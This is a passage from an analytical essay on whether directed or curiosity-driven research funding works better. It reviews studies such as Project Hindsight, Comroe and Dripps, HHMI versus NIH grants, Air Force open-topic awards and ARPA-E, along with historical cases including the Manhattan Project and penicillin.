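The longer window is also biased, in this case toward undirected research. The American military spent very little on research before 1940, so a trace that runs back to the 1850s includes decades with little directed research to find. That alone raises the undirected share. The categories also don't match exactly. Hindsight counted developing a new material as technology, while TRACES may have counted some of that work as nonmission research.

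Both studies also counted events, which gives a discovery that opened a whole field the same weight as a small improvement. The Hindsight teams found only two cases, the thermal battery and the transistor with related solid-state devices, in which recent science had given engineers a fundamentally different way to reach an objective. Isenson defended equal weights by pointing out that a transistor would be of little use in a missile's computer if the other parts were still large and leaky. A finished missile does need all its parts, but that doesn't mean the parts were equally hard to discover, or that another laboratory would have found each of them just as soon.

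Hindsight's method also tended to miss older science because it relied on engineers to name their sources, and an engineer who uses Ohm's law doesn't think of it as a contribution from Georg Ohm. Fewer than 16 percent of the technological events drew on science from after 1935. The rest came from nineteenth-century theory, trial and error, or inventions that needed no scientific explanation. Sherwin and Isenson thought that undirected science reached engineers mostly through general theories, handbooks and university courses. They wrote that their results did not call into question the value of undirected science over 50 years or more.

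On this reading, the two studies hardly conflict. Hindsight is fairly good evidence about how to improve an existing kind of weapon within about 15 years, a problem for which most of the basic science is already known. TRACES is weaker evidence about where new kinds of device come from, because it relies on five hand-picked cases. Each agency got an answer that suited its budget, but the results also fit the idea that directing research works better on mature problems.

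### Heart and lung medicine

In 1966, the year Hindsight's first results appeared, President Lyndon Johnson said that a great deal of basic research had been done and that it was time to "zero in on the targets." Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, two American physicians, objected to applying lessons from weapons to medicine and carried out a long study of their own, published in 1976. In *From Bedside to Bench* (2003), Grant, Green and Mason reconstructed Comroe and Dripps's method as far as they could and tried to repeat it.

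Comroe and Dripps asked 40 physicians to list the most important recent advances against heart and lung disease, then had another 40 to 50 specialists vote. The top ten included open-heart surgery, drugs for high blood pressure and the prevention of polio. With the help of consultants, they worked out what doctors had needed to know before each advance was possible. For open-heart surgery, this included blood typing, anticoagulants and a machine that could do the work of the heart and lungs. They examined about 4,000 papers and chose 529 as essential. In 41 percent of these, the authors had expressed no interest in any human disease. Comroe and Dripps classified 62 percent of the research as basic.

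The second figure, 62 percent, became the famous one, but it is easy to misread. Comroe and Dripps called a study basic if it looked for the mechanism behind an effect, whatever the reason for looking. Their 62 percent combines 37 percent that was basic with no clinical aim and 25 percent that was basic with a clinical aim, the kind of research Stokes associated with Pasteur. The 41 percent is more relevant to the argument between Bush and the planners, but it is based only on what the papers stated, and a scientist may have had a practical purpose and left it out.

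Individual advances also differed widely from the average. Papers with no clinical aim made up 56 percent of the essential work on high blood pressure but only 16 percent for polio and 17 percent for surgery on blood vessels. If the specialists had voted for more advances like the last two, Comroe and Dripps would have had a much weaker reply to Hindsight.

### The attempt to repeat it

Grant and colleagues studied a different field, intensive care for newborn babies, and struggled to decide what knowledge had been essential. Under a strict definition, every advance seemed to follow the same generic path from a laboratory discovery through animal and human trials, while a looser definition produced a list with no obvious end. For example, doctors had known for years that giving steroids to women about to deliver early could help the baby's lungs, but the treatment spread only after a meta-analysis,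 a statistical study that pooled the earlier trials. The list would therefore have to include the mathematics of pooling trials.

They also couldn't find a rule that would lead an independent researcher to pick the same key papers. Comroe and Dripps hadn't reported how often they and their reviewers agreed, and the reviewers had tended to pick more papers than they did. Hindsight did better, because two teams separately traced the same torpedo and the larger sample contained about 90 percent of the events in the smaller one.

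Grant and colleagues therefore replaced expert judgment with citations. They took five advances in the care of newborns, collected papers on each from 1995 to 1999, and identified the papers that these cited most often. They repeated the step until they had four generations of papers, the oldest typically about 17 years older than the newest. To classify the research, they used a standard scheme that assigns each journal to one of four levels, from clinical observation to basic science. They reported that between 2 and 21 percent of the oldest generation was basic, depending on the advance. (Their own table gives 23 percent for steroids before birth.)

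The two figures measure different things, so this one does not refute the 62 percent. A 17-year trace is short, much like Hindsight's, and in three of the five advances the basic share rose as the trace went further back. The citation method also favors papers that many others cite, while Comroe and Dripps looked for papers without which the advance could not have happened. A clinical review can easily be much cited without having been essential to the advance.

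The classification matters even more. More than a third of the papers in the oldest generation appeared in journals that had no level, and Grant and colleagues included these in the total. Without them, the basic share of that generation ranges from 3 percent for ultrasound to 39 percent for replacement surfactant, a substance that keeps premature babies' lungs from collapsing. The scheme also puts journals such as *Immunology* one level short of basic, although many of their papers are about mechanisms, and Comroe and Dripps would have counted those as basic. If that level counts as basic too, the share rises to 72 percent for surfactant and 73 percent for steroids, but only 11 percent for ultrasound. These recalculations assume that the unclassified journals resemble the others, which may be wrong, but they show that the same papers can support either side.

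Grant and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their method. They asked an expert to check the newest papers on steroids, and 20 percent were unrelated to the subject. Their criticism of Comroe and Dripps is still sound, since nobody can repeat that work from its published description, but their own numbers are not strong enough to replace that study's results.

The steroid treatment needed both kinds of research. In 1969 Liggins, a scientist studying how steroid hormones set off labor in sheep, reported that lambs born early after the treatment had well-aerated lungs, while many untreated lambs died of breathing trouble. Grant and colleagues call this a basic observation whose medical use nobody could have predicted. A trial in pregnant women followed in 1972, and the treatment became routine in the 1990s. The sheep research may have been necessary to find the treatment, and doctors would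 have had little reason to adopt it without the trials and the meta-analysis.

### Counting the research that led nowhere

Like the famous cases that each side cites, these traces all start from successes, so they can't show which kind of research yields more for the money. Suppose a ministry spends $90 million on directed research and $10 million on undirected research, and a later trace finds nine useful results from the directed research and one from the undirected. Directed research would appear nine times as productive, although both kinds produced one result for every $10 million.

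This problem affects Hindsight. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering noted that the department sponsored relatively little undirected research, so such research's small share of events might partly reflect its small share of spending. The office nevertheless suggested, as one possible conclusion, that the budget for science should be about a tenth of the budget for weapons technology, because that was roughly the ratio of science events to technology events. This reasoning is circular, because past budgets helped determine how many events of each kind there were to find.

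Isenson also estimated that the events behind the 20 systems cost about $600 million of the roughly $10 billion that the department spent on research between 1945 and 1963. The rest went to other systems or to work that nobody used. The project did not try to separate the two because, Isenson said, failure in research is extremely hard to define. The Navaho missile, for example, failed but supplied useful technology to several others.

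Grant and colleagues recommended starting with the research and following it forward, which avoids much of the bias toward successes. Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat did this in *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (2017), using 27 years of grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research. About 10 percent of the grants led directly to a patent, and about 30 percent produced a paper that a patent later cited. Grants for basic research were not systematically more or less likely to produce such a paper than grants for applied research.

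This is better evidence than any of the backward traces, because the grants that led to no patent stay in the count. It offers little support for the idea that a funder can raise its yield simply by avoiding basic science. But patent citations are a crude measure. They give the same weight to a grant behind a major drug as to one behind a patent that no company ever used, and they could easily miss an advance like giving steroids before birth, where doctors found a new use for existing drugs. The labels "basic" and "applied" also don't show who chose the question. Scientists propose most NIH projects themselves, including many aimed at a disease, so the comparison is mainly between different subjects within investigator-led research. It can't show what the same scientists would have produced if the funder had picked the problem or waited longer before judging the results.

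## Comparing funding schemes

Some funders run two schemes at once, so economists can follow similar people or firms under different rules. This gives better evidence of what would have happened under another scheme than working backward from successes does. No such study compares a purely mission-oriented scheme with a purely curiosity-driven one. In each study, the schemes differ in some of the funder's three levers (problem choice, approach choice and the review horizon), and the result applies only to those levers.

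### Short and long reviews in biology

Scientists funded by the standard NIH grant, the R01, choose their own problems but face frequent review. Azoulay (2015), in *Funding Breakthrough Research at the National Institutes of Health*, a teaching case for business students, describes the rules as they stood in 2014. R01s made up half of what the agency spent on outside researchers and averaged $1.7 million over three to five years. A panel of volunteer scientists, known as a study section, judged each proposal on the importance of the question, the method, the novelty, the team and the laboratory. Three members read it first, and the full panel usually discussed only the better half of the proposals. Each NIH institute then funded the proposals assigned to it in order of rank until its money ran out. That year, NIH made 9,241 awards from 51,073 applications for research projects, a success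 rate of 18 percent.

The panels gave a lot of weight to preliminary results, which favored work that the applicant had already half finished. In 1980 Mario Capecchi, of the University of Utah, applied for an R01 grant to cover three projects. The reviewers liked the two that extended his earlier research. They advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought the new DNA would almost never find its target. NIH gave him the grant anyway, and he put nearly all his effort into the third project. Within four years he had strong evidence that it could work. The reviewers who renewed his grant wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice," and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize. NIH did not stop Capecchi from working on the problem he preferred, but he said later that his funding would have ended abruptly if he had not had strong data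 by the renewal deadline.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds people instead of projects, appointing about 20 investigators a year. In the 1990s an appointment lasted several years, and the institute usually renewed it at least once. Investigators regarded the first review as lenient. The second, about ten years in, could end the appointment, but the institute would continue funding the scientist for two more years while they looked for other money. Investigators could also abandon a failing line of work and start another without asking permission, and reviewers gave them detailed comments. This arrangement resembles the contract in Manso's model, which tolerates early failure and rewards late success.

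*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 biologists appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes who relied mostly on NIH grants. The main difference between the two funding schemes was the time between reviews, although HHMI investigators also had more freedom to change their problem and approach.

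The 73 were stronger to begin with, so the economists had to adjust the comparison. They estimated each scientist's chance of being appointed from factors including high-impact papers as head of a laboratory, past NIH funding, gender, degree and career age. They then gave more weight to the prize winners whose estimated chance was higher. Suppose Howard Hughes appoints 40 of 80 scientists with several early high-impact papers, and 10 of 110 with only one. Among those it passes over, 40 have several such papers and 100 have one. If each of those 100 counts as a tenth of a person, the comparison group has a weighted mix of 40 to 10, the same as the appointees.

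The economists also compared changes in the number of hits instead of levels. If the appointees went from two hits a year to five, and the weighted comparison group went from two to three, the economists would attribute two of the appointees' three extra hits to the appointment.

By their preferred estimates, an appointment led a scientist to publish 39 percent more papers, 96 percent more hits (papers in the top 1 percent by citations) and 35 percent more flops (papers that did worse than the scientist's least-cited earlier work). The economists read the flops as a sign of risk-taking, because merely picking better scientists shouldn't have led to more flops. But flops rose by about as much as papers did. A scientist who went from 100 papers with 20 flops to 139 papers with 27 would be failing at roughly the same rate as before. Hits became much more common while the share of flops hardly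 fell, and this is better evidence of risk-taking, since a scientist who had simply improved should have flopped less often.

### Whether the appointees were already better

José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, thinks the 96 percent figure is implausibly high. Before their appointments, the Howard Hughes scientists already had, on average, 2.3 times as many top-1-percent papers as the prize winners, and by the end of their careers they had 2.65 times as many. The most successful of the 73 appointees finished with 144 such papers, compared with 38 for the most successful of the 393 prize winners.

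An initial gap doesn't invalidate the result, because the weighting narrows it and the comparison of changes removes any part that stays constant. The career totals also seem to include papers from before the appointment, which would make a later change look smaller than it was. Ricón's objection therefore depends on whether the appointees would have pulled further ahead without the appointment.

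He supports it with an analogy to fund managers. Among the 100 funds with the best returns over five years, a few have skilled managers and the rest have been lucky, but their past returns look the same. Afterward the skilled managers keep doing well and the lucky ones fall back to the average. If Howard Hughes can spot the skilled scientists and the economists can't, the appointees will appear to benefit from an award that did nothing. The prize winners' output of top papers declined after the starting date, which fits the analogy. Howard Hughes also interviewed its candidates, while the economists had only the written record, and their model explained just 16 percent of the variation in who got appointed.

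Azoulay and his coauthors had anticipated some of this. The appointees and the prize winners matched closely at the start in how novel their topics were and how wide a range of journals cited them, so the appointees had not visibly begun to explore. Similar panels, sometimes with the same members, had chosen both groups. Scientists also couldn't apply to Howard Hughes in those years, because universities nominated them for a few places. These are good reasons to doubt that the institute simply selected scientists who were already inclined to explore, but weaker reasons to doubt that it selected people who were about to do better work, as the fund managers illustrate.

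The estimated effect also depends on the method. Ricón points out that a simpler before-and-after comparison in the same paper gives 43 percent instead of 96, and that the economists thought this comparison less vulnerable to trends that began before the appointment. The 43 percent is the safer figure, though it may still partly reflect the committee's skill at judging people. The evidence that appointees moved to newer ideas is weak. By one measure, the keywords on their papers were about ten days (0.027 years) newer.

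Money is another possible explanation. Azoulay later acknowledged that incomplete budget data had kept the team from separating the effect of the institute's rules from the effect of its funding. Many Howard Hughes investigators also held NIH grants, so they still faced some short review cycles. The paper describes a typical R01 as lasting three years, but Ricón found that fewer than a tenth now run for three years or less, so the same comparison today would involve a smaller difference in how long funding lasts.

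NIH tried a similar scheme, the Director's Pioneer Award, which gives selected scientists five years of flexible money. An evaluation that Nintil discusses followed 35 early winners. Outside experts rated their papers well above those of matched R01 holders and only slightly below those of Howard Hughes investigators. The finalists who missed the award did less well, but they had started with slightly weaker records. Spending the same money on randomly chosen R01s would have produced about twice as many papers and, in most cases, more total citations. A funder who cares only about the few best results might still prefer the Pioneer Award. Eighty percent of the applicants who didn't win still pursued at least part of their idea, using other grants or no funding.

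Studies that use this kind of weighting don't always find a benefit. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* used it to compare winners and losers of British awards for young medical researchers. The winners went on to raise more research money, but published no more than the losers and received no more citations. Winning an award is evidently not enough to improve a scientist's papers, so any real effect at Howard Hughes probably came from the terms of its funding or the much larger sums.

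Newer studies directly examine how reviewers treat risk. *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) reports a finding by Azoulay and Greenblatt that NIH renewed R01 grants 4 to 9.5 percent less often when the first round of results reflected greater risk-taking. The penalty is modest, but scientists who depend on successive grants face it repeatedly. Franzoni and Veugelers also describe a study of the European Research Council, which funds investigator-led research. Young applicants who won grants went on to do more novel work than those who lost, partly because the losers had moved to safer topics, apparently to prepare for their next application. Some of the gap may therefore reflect harm that the competition did to the losers rather than a benefit of winning.

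### Specified and open competitions

The US Air Force changed a different feature of its funding, the choice of problem. Its small-business research program had long asked for specific products, such as a durable conductive coating to replace the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In May 2018 it added open competitions, in which a firm could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, compared the two kinds of competition. Both served the same broad mission and used the same review process, sometimes with the same reviewers. They differed mainly in whether the Air Force or the firm named the product. A specified award paid about $150,000 for nine months of work, and an open award paid about $50,000 for three months.

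Howell and colleagues used regression discontinuity to find out whether an award changed a firm's prospects. If a scholarship goes to every student who scores at least 70 on an exam, students who score 69 and 70 are nearly alike, but only those with 70 get the money. A sudden gap in their later results therefore probably comes from the scholarship. In each Air Force competition, three officials scored every proposal independently, and the budget determined how far down the ranking the money went. The economists lined up the competitions at their cutoffs and looked for a jump in outcomes between firms that had barely lost and firms that had barely won. There was no jump at the cutoff in the firms' earlier records, which suggests that officials hadn't adjusted scores to help their favorites win.

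The main sample had 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won one of these awards. Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of getting a later defense contract outside the program by 11.4 percentage points, of attracting venture capital by 12 points, and of obtaining a patent by 8.9 points. Winning a specified award raised none of these chances. It did seem to make a firm more likely to win further awards from the same small-business program, which the Air Force regards as a failure because it wants firms to move on to larger contracts. All these estimates have wide margins of error, so the direction of the effects is more certain than their size.

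Firms that applied to the open competitions were also more often based near San Francisco, Boston or New York, and 9.7 percent already had venture capital, compared with 2.3 percent in the specified competitions. If such firms benefit more from any award, the Air Force could have recruited them while keeping its specified topics.

Howell and colleagues therefore looked for differences within the old program. They judged how specific a topic was by how similar its proposals were. A request for a silver-paint replacement, for example, attracts more similar proposals than a looser request does. Winning an award in the least specific third of topics led to more patents, and to more original and more highly cited ones, than winning in the other topics. Winning a tightly specified award reduced patenting. The results for defense contracts pointed the same way but were weaker, and those for venture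 capital were inconclusive. This test can't settle the question alone, because the Air Force didn't choose at random which topics to leave loose, and a loose topic might come from a more active field.

In a further test of 507 firms that had applied to a specified competition before trying an open one, an open award raised the chance of a later defense contract by about 15 percentage points. The benefit of openness therefore extended beyond newcomers who would never have answered a specified call.

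The Small Business Technology Council (SBTC), an industry group, objected to an earlier version of the study. SBTC wanted the Air Force to reverse its new budget split and put 80 percent into specified topics. It argued that firms with venture capital were likely to raise more of it with or without an award. It also cited the study's own averages, in which 32 percent of the specified group later won other defense contracts, compared with 15 percent of the open group. The specified group also had a larger share of firms that obtained patents in those averages.

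The method deals fairly well with both points. It compares winners with losers in the same competition, and the later version of the study also adjusts for earlier venture funding, with similar results. A high average among winners doesn't show that an award helped. If 32 percent of winners and 32 percent of near-losers get a later contract, the award hasn't changed the chance of getting one.

The council also doubted that research funded from 2017 to 2019 had been given enough time to mature. The worry is reasonable for specified projects, which may take longer than adapting a finished product. But Howell and colleagues found no benefit from specified awards made between 2003 and 2016 either, apart from more awards of the same kind, and those firms had much longer to succeed.

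The council's best argument is that the program should be judged by whether a military office spends its own money to carry a particular project forward. Howell and colleagues counted any later defense contract outside the program, whether or not it involved the technology in the original proposal. The council reported that follow-on contracts of its preferred kind fell by a third from the first nine months of fiscal year 2020 to the same period of fiscal year 2021. That total probably includes many projects from before the change, so the drop is hard to blame on open topics. A project-by-project count would still be a better measure than either side has.

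The study is also about applied work by small firms, and much of the benefit seems to come from introducing the Air Force to technology it hadn't known about. The firm Aevum, which designs rockets that launch from drones, won a $50,000 open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million launch contract in September, too soon to have invented much in between. Howell and colleagues also found no effect from winning the program's larger second-stage awards, which would be strange if the benefit came from the research money itself. The open competition helped because the firms knew more than the Air Force about what already existed. For an unsolved scientific problem, there may be no finished technology to discover, and the applicants may know as little as the funder.

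Even so, the result is a reason to be wary of narrow specifications. In an earlier study, Howell found strong benefits from the Energy Department's version of the program, in which the department typically names a broad area such as solar hardware. A funder can set a mission at that level without describing the product it wants.

### Persuading scientists to change topics

A funder that names a topic also needs scientists willing to work on it. NIH sometimes sets money aside for a subject it thinks people are neglecting and requests applications, leaving scientists to propose how to study it. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses these requests to estimate how much money it takes to change a scientist's direction.

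Getting scientists to change direction is expensive. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the size of a funding offer mattered to scientists, but much less than its similarity to their existing work. An earlier version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers called a qualitatively small difference, took four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. Those figures imply a starting point of about $330,000 a year, close to the annual value of a five-year R01.

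The extra money isn't all wasted, because it also pays for research. In the 2018 version, the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were about even. The published version is more favorable to direction. Myers concluded that the extra cost may be more than offset, because the scientists who pursue targeted grants appear to be more productive. This advantage may come partly from which scientists respond to the offer. If so, a funder that targeted every grant would soon run out of such scientists.

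The cost of moving scientists is likely to be highest for an immature problem, since few people will be working on anything close to it. The move may also damage their work for a while. Franzoni and Veugelers cite a finding by Hill and colleagues that the impact of scientists' papers falls steeply as they move further from their previous work. A funder could avoid both problems by training newcomers, who have less to give up, but would then wait years for them to gain experience.

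NIH has recently issued far fewer requests for proposals. In *I Wrote Research Funding Announcements for NIH for 22 Years* (2026), a former program official counts 756 funding announcements in 2024, 120 in 2025 and 14 in 2026 up to mid-March. If the decline lasts, researchers will be able to see what happens to neglected diseases when a large funder mostly waits for proposals. But US public funding for science has tightened over the same period, so it will be difficult to separate the effects of the two changes.

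### Program managers who can stop projects

The agencies in these studies mostly choose projects and then leave them alone until the next review. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) gives much more power to individual program managers. Congress and the Energy Department copied the model in 2009 to create ARPA-E, an agency for high-risk energy research. Its managers, called program directors, are technical experts who serve short terms. They define an area of need, invite proposals, choose among them and follow the work closely, and they can change or end a project that is going badly. ARPA-E therefore moves all three levers at once, because the director sets the problem, applicants propose approaches, and the director can shorten the review horizon at any time.

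*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) compares 25 startups that won ARPA-E funding in 2010 with promising applicants the agency turned down, startups funded by an older Energy Department office, and other clean-energy startups, 1,287 companies in total. Between 2011 and 2014, the ARPA-E startups filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar companies (plausible range 1.5 to 3.2 times), after adjusting for age, technology, earlier patents and earlier venture capital. The startups funded by the older office had no such advantage, so a government grant alone doesn't explain the difference.

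The older office isn't a clear example of free research, though, because it allocated money using road maps of existing technologies. In 2010 it backed eight solar startups. ARPA-E looked for areas that other funders had overlooked, and backed one solar company and nine in energy storage. So ARPA-E, whose managers had more power, was less bound to an official plan.

Goldstein and colleagues couldn't tell whether ARPA-E had made its companies more inventive or had picked inventive ones. Before the award, 56 percent of the winners had filed a patent and 56 percent had raised venture capital, compared with 38 and 18 percent of the rejected applicants. The study adjusted for those differences, but an earlier one had found that selection depended mainly on the director's judgment, which no data set records. The Howard Hughes comparison has the same problem, though its sample is much larger. ARPA-E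 also publicizes patents as a measure of its success, so its directors may have encouraged companies to file applications that others wouldn't have bothered with.

The commercial results were less impressive. The ARPA-E companies did better than the rejected applicants, but they were no more likely than similar clean-energy startups to survive, find a buyer or go public, and didn't clearly raise more venture capital. With only 25 ARPA-E companies, the study could easily have missed a real advantage. The data were consistent with these companies raising anywhere from 30 percent less venture capital than similar startups to five times as much.

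ITIF's *ARPA-E* (2017), a report by an American technology-policy institute, had reached a more favorable conclusion, finding that firms with ARPA-E money raised more private capital than other clean-energy startups. Both results may be right, because ARPA-E tended to choose companies that already had investors, and such companies would probably have raised more than others even without its help. The same caution applies to the totals that supporters cite. The Association of American Universities, or AAU (2026), credits ARPA-E's $4.21 billion of spending with $15.2 billion in later private investment, 173 companies and 1,240 patents, but doesn't estimate what the same teams would have achieved without it.

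None of these studies isolated the effect of the power to stop a project, the most distinctive part of the model. To measure it, an agency could choose a set of projects, let directors end some of them early and guarantee the others a full term. Without such a comparison, researchers can't rule out that the patents were due to the directors' choice of topics and companies or to their supervision.

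### The comparisons side by side

| Study | Lever varied | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azoulay and colleagues | Mainly the review horizon, with some extra freedom of problem and approach | Papers, papers in the top 1 percent by citations, flops | 39 percent more papers, 96 percent more top papers (43 percent by a plainer method), 35 percent more flops |
| Pioneer Award evaluation, as discussed on Nintil | Freedom of problem and approach, along with larger grants | Expert ratings, papers and citations | Higher-rated papers per scientist, but fewer papers per dollar |
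| Howell and colleagues | Problem choice | Later defense contracts, venture capital, patents | Open awards added 11.4, 12 and 8.9 percentage points; specified awards added nothing |
| Myers | Problem choice | Money needed to change a scientist's topic, productivity of grants | High cost for a small change, possibly offset by more productive scientists |
| Goldstein and colleagues | All three together | Patents, venture capital, survival, sale or public offering | Twice the patents of similar startups, with no clear business advantage |

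## Wartime and space programs

Politicians who want to direct research at a hard problem usually cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Apollo, which put astronauts on the Moon, rather than comparisons of grant schemes. Neither program had a control group, but historians can reconstruct what the leaders knew at each point and what they chose to do, which gives some idea of how much direction contributed.

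### The bomb as a series of decisions

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the hope of harnessing atomic energy as "moonshine." *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the US Energy Department's history, records that Einstein and Bohr also thought the prospect remote. In 1934 Enrico Fermi began bombarding elements with neutrons, and he split uranium without realizing it. In December 1938 two Berlin chemists, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found barium, a much lighter element, among the products of a similar experiment. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had broken in two and released a great deal of energy. A government that wanted an atomic bomb in 1933 would hardly have known what to ask its physicists to do.

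By the spring of 1940, physicists knew that a splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons, usually two, which might split other nuclei and start a chain reaction. Experimenters at Columbia University and the University of Minnesota had shown that slow neutrons split uranium-235, which makes up only one part in 140 of natural uranium. Fermi had guessed that the common form, uranium-238, was responsible. Nobody yet knew how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, or how to separate it from uranium-238, which is chemically identical and only about one percent heavier. Private foundations were paying for most of this research, and the federal government's first contribution, in February 1940, was $6,000.

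In 1941 two American reviews failed to convince Vannevar Bush that an atomic bomb could be ready in time to matter. Britain's MAUD Committee convinced him with its estimate that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, which could be ready in about two years. Bush took these findings to President Roosevelt that October. The committee was right that a bomb was possible, but it recommended only one way of making the material, gaseous diffusion. It dismissed plutonium and electromagnetic separation, both of which were used to make the bombs. If Bush had also followed its advice on the method, the United States might well have had no bomb in 1945.

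In May 1942 the program's leaders compared four routes. Gaseous diffusion forced uranium gas through a porous barrier, which the lighter atoms cross more easily. A centrifuge spun the gas to separate the two forms. The electromagnetic method used magnets to bend a stream of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter ones bent more. The last route used a pile, a large stack of graphite and uranium, to turn the common form of uranium into plutonium, which also splits readily. The leaders couldn't tell which route was most promising, so they recommended developing all four toward full production.

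If each route had a 40 percent chance of working in time, independently of the others, backing one would give a 40 percent chance of a bomb, and backing all four would give an 87 percent chance. Backing all four is worthwhile only when the prize is very large, and the leaders believed that the war might depend on the bomb.

The leaders of the Manhattan Project did not pursue every route to fissile material for long. Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who took command in September 1942, promised decisions by the end of the year. In October he gave the Chicago physicists, who were arguing about the design of a production pile, one week to decide. He told them that even a wrong decision was better than none, and that they should pursue more than one design if none stood out, but he left the choice to them. In November the leaders dropped the centrifuge, because its parts kept failing from vibration,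 and moved the other methods to full-scale construction without pilot plants. Some had been tempted to rely entirely on the electromagnetic method until James Conant, the president of Harvard and Vannevar Bush's deputy, talked them out of it.

On December 2, 1942, Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction. The day before, Groves had told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works. The experiment showed that a pile could work, but an enormous amount of engineering remained. The economists Gross and Sampat note in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (2022) that Fermi's pile would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for a bomb.

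Skipping the pilot plants caused setbacks. At Oak Ridge, the town that the Army built in Tennessee for the uranium plants, Groves had to shut down the first electromagnetic unit in December 1943 because rust and sediment had shorted out its magnets. Builders started work on the gaseous diffusion plant before anyone could make a usable barrier for it.

Part of the solution came from outside the project. In 1940 a government committee had considered and rejected another separation method, liquid thermal diffusion. The physicist Philip Abelson kept working on it for the Navy, which wanted atomic power for submarines. Roosevelt had excluded the Navy from the bomb program, and Groves hadn't kept up with its research. In April 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, suggested that Groves take a closer look at Abelson's work. Groves ordered a plant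 21 times the size of Abelson's and gave the builder 90 days to get it running, so that its slightly enriched uranium could feed the electromagnetic plant. This is a good example of Isenson's point that a field needs more than one funder, and of a drawback of secrecy that Polanyi would have expected.

### The change to implosion

The biggest change in direction came that summer at Los Alamos. The simplest bomb design was a gun that fired one piece of uranium or plutonium into another. The physicist Seth Neddermeyer was testing an alternative, implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of material evenly from all sides. Deke Parsons, who ran the laboratory's ordnance work, gave implosion a low priority because the gun seemed so practical. Implosion gained support in late 1943, when the visiting mathematician John von Neumann argued that much faster compression would work better and require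 less material.

The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that some of the plutonium made in a reactor would absorb extra neutrons and become plutonium-240. In a gun-type bomb, plutonium-240 would start the reaction too early, melting the two pieces of plutonium before they came together. Measurements on plutonium from the experimental reactor at Oak Ridge confirmed the problem, and the project gave up the plutonium gun on July 17, 1944. According to the Department of Energy, an implosion weapon seemed unlikely to work at that point. Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory the same month, with one division to design the device and another to develop the explosives. The first implosion bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945.

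Oppenheimer could redirect the laboratory this quickly partly because Neddermeyer had already started work on the alternative. Clear feedback also helped. People who disagreed about the best design still accepted the same measurements of a plutonium sample, so support for the plutonium gun ended within weeks instead of dividing the laboratory for years. A full test later showed in less than a second whether the new design worked.

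By the end of the war Groves had spent about $2.2 billion. The Congressional Research Service (2009) puts the cost at roughly $22 billion in 2008 dollars, spread over five fiscal years. Most of the money went into factories and towns. Oak Ridge was planned for 13,000 people and grew to 75,000. Before the Army took over the research contracts in May 1943, Bush's office had committed about $19 million to studying fission, less than one percent of the final total.

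### Radar and penicillin

Gross and Sampat think the Office of Scientific Research and Development is a better wartime model than the bomb alone. At its peak the office had about 1,500 staff, and by the middle of 1946 it had spent $536 million on dozens of problems, from submarine detection to malaria. Its contracts did not prescribe a method, as Bush had stressed. But they often ran for only about six months, with an informal understanding that the office would extend them if the work was going well, so projects came up for review quickly.

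Frequent review did little harm in radar, because researchers can quickly show progress on a radar set. Physicists already understood how radio waves reflect from an object, but equipment was too crude at the very high frequencies the military wanted. In the autumn of 1940 a British delegation brought the United States the cavity magnetron, a compact source of powerful microwaves, and Bush's organization set up the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to exploit it. Some 20 scientists started work in November, and by January they were testing sets on the roof. The laboratory eventually employed nearly 4,000 people and supported work on more than 100 radar systems. It improved the technology step by step instead of funding rival routes. It also sent scientists to the front to explore uses and train operators, because the office had learned that soldiers testing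 new equipment on their own often misused it or drew the wrong conclusions.

Penicillin is more informative, because the office pursued two ways of producing it. Alexander Fleming had reported in 1929 that a mold stopped bacteria from growing, and a decade later Howard Florey and Ernst Chain purified the active substance at Oxford. One American effort tried to grow the mold on a huge scale, while the other tried to synthesize the drug, which meant first working out its structure. Some chemists promised results within months.

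Firms growing the mold made about 40 million units of penicillin a month in 1942, enough to treat roughly 40 patients. In June 1945 they made nearly 650 billion, enough for about 650,000. The synthetic program never produced a usable supply, and the office shut it down. Both efforts had the same sponsor and the same urgent need, but the firms growing the mold started with a known way of making the drug, while the synthetic program lacked a basic piece of chemistry. The comparison is imperfect because the synthetic program also suffered from poor exchange of results with the British and a shortage of penicillin to test. Its results later helped chemists develop the semi-synthetic penicillins of the 1950s. Gross and Sampat add that the prospect of a synthetic drug may have made firms slower to invest in growing the mold, a hidden drawback of backing two routes.

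The malaria program also relied on earlier work. Researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people, and their search contributed chloroquine, a major treatment after the war. But the drug that protected the troops was atabrine, which German chemists had developed before the war.

Bush had chosen his problems with such limits in mind. He ranked the atomic bomb above advanced rockets because he thought the bomb was more likely to be ready during the war. The office's successes therefore reflect good judgment about which problems could be solved in time, as well as good management of the research.

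### What the wartime money left behind

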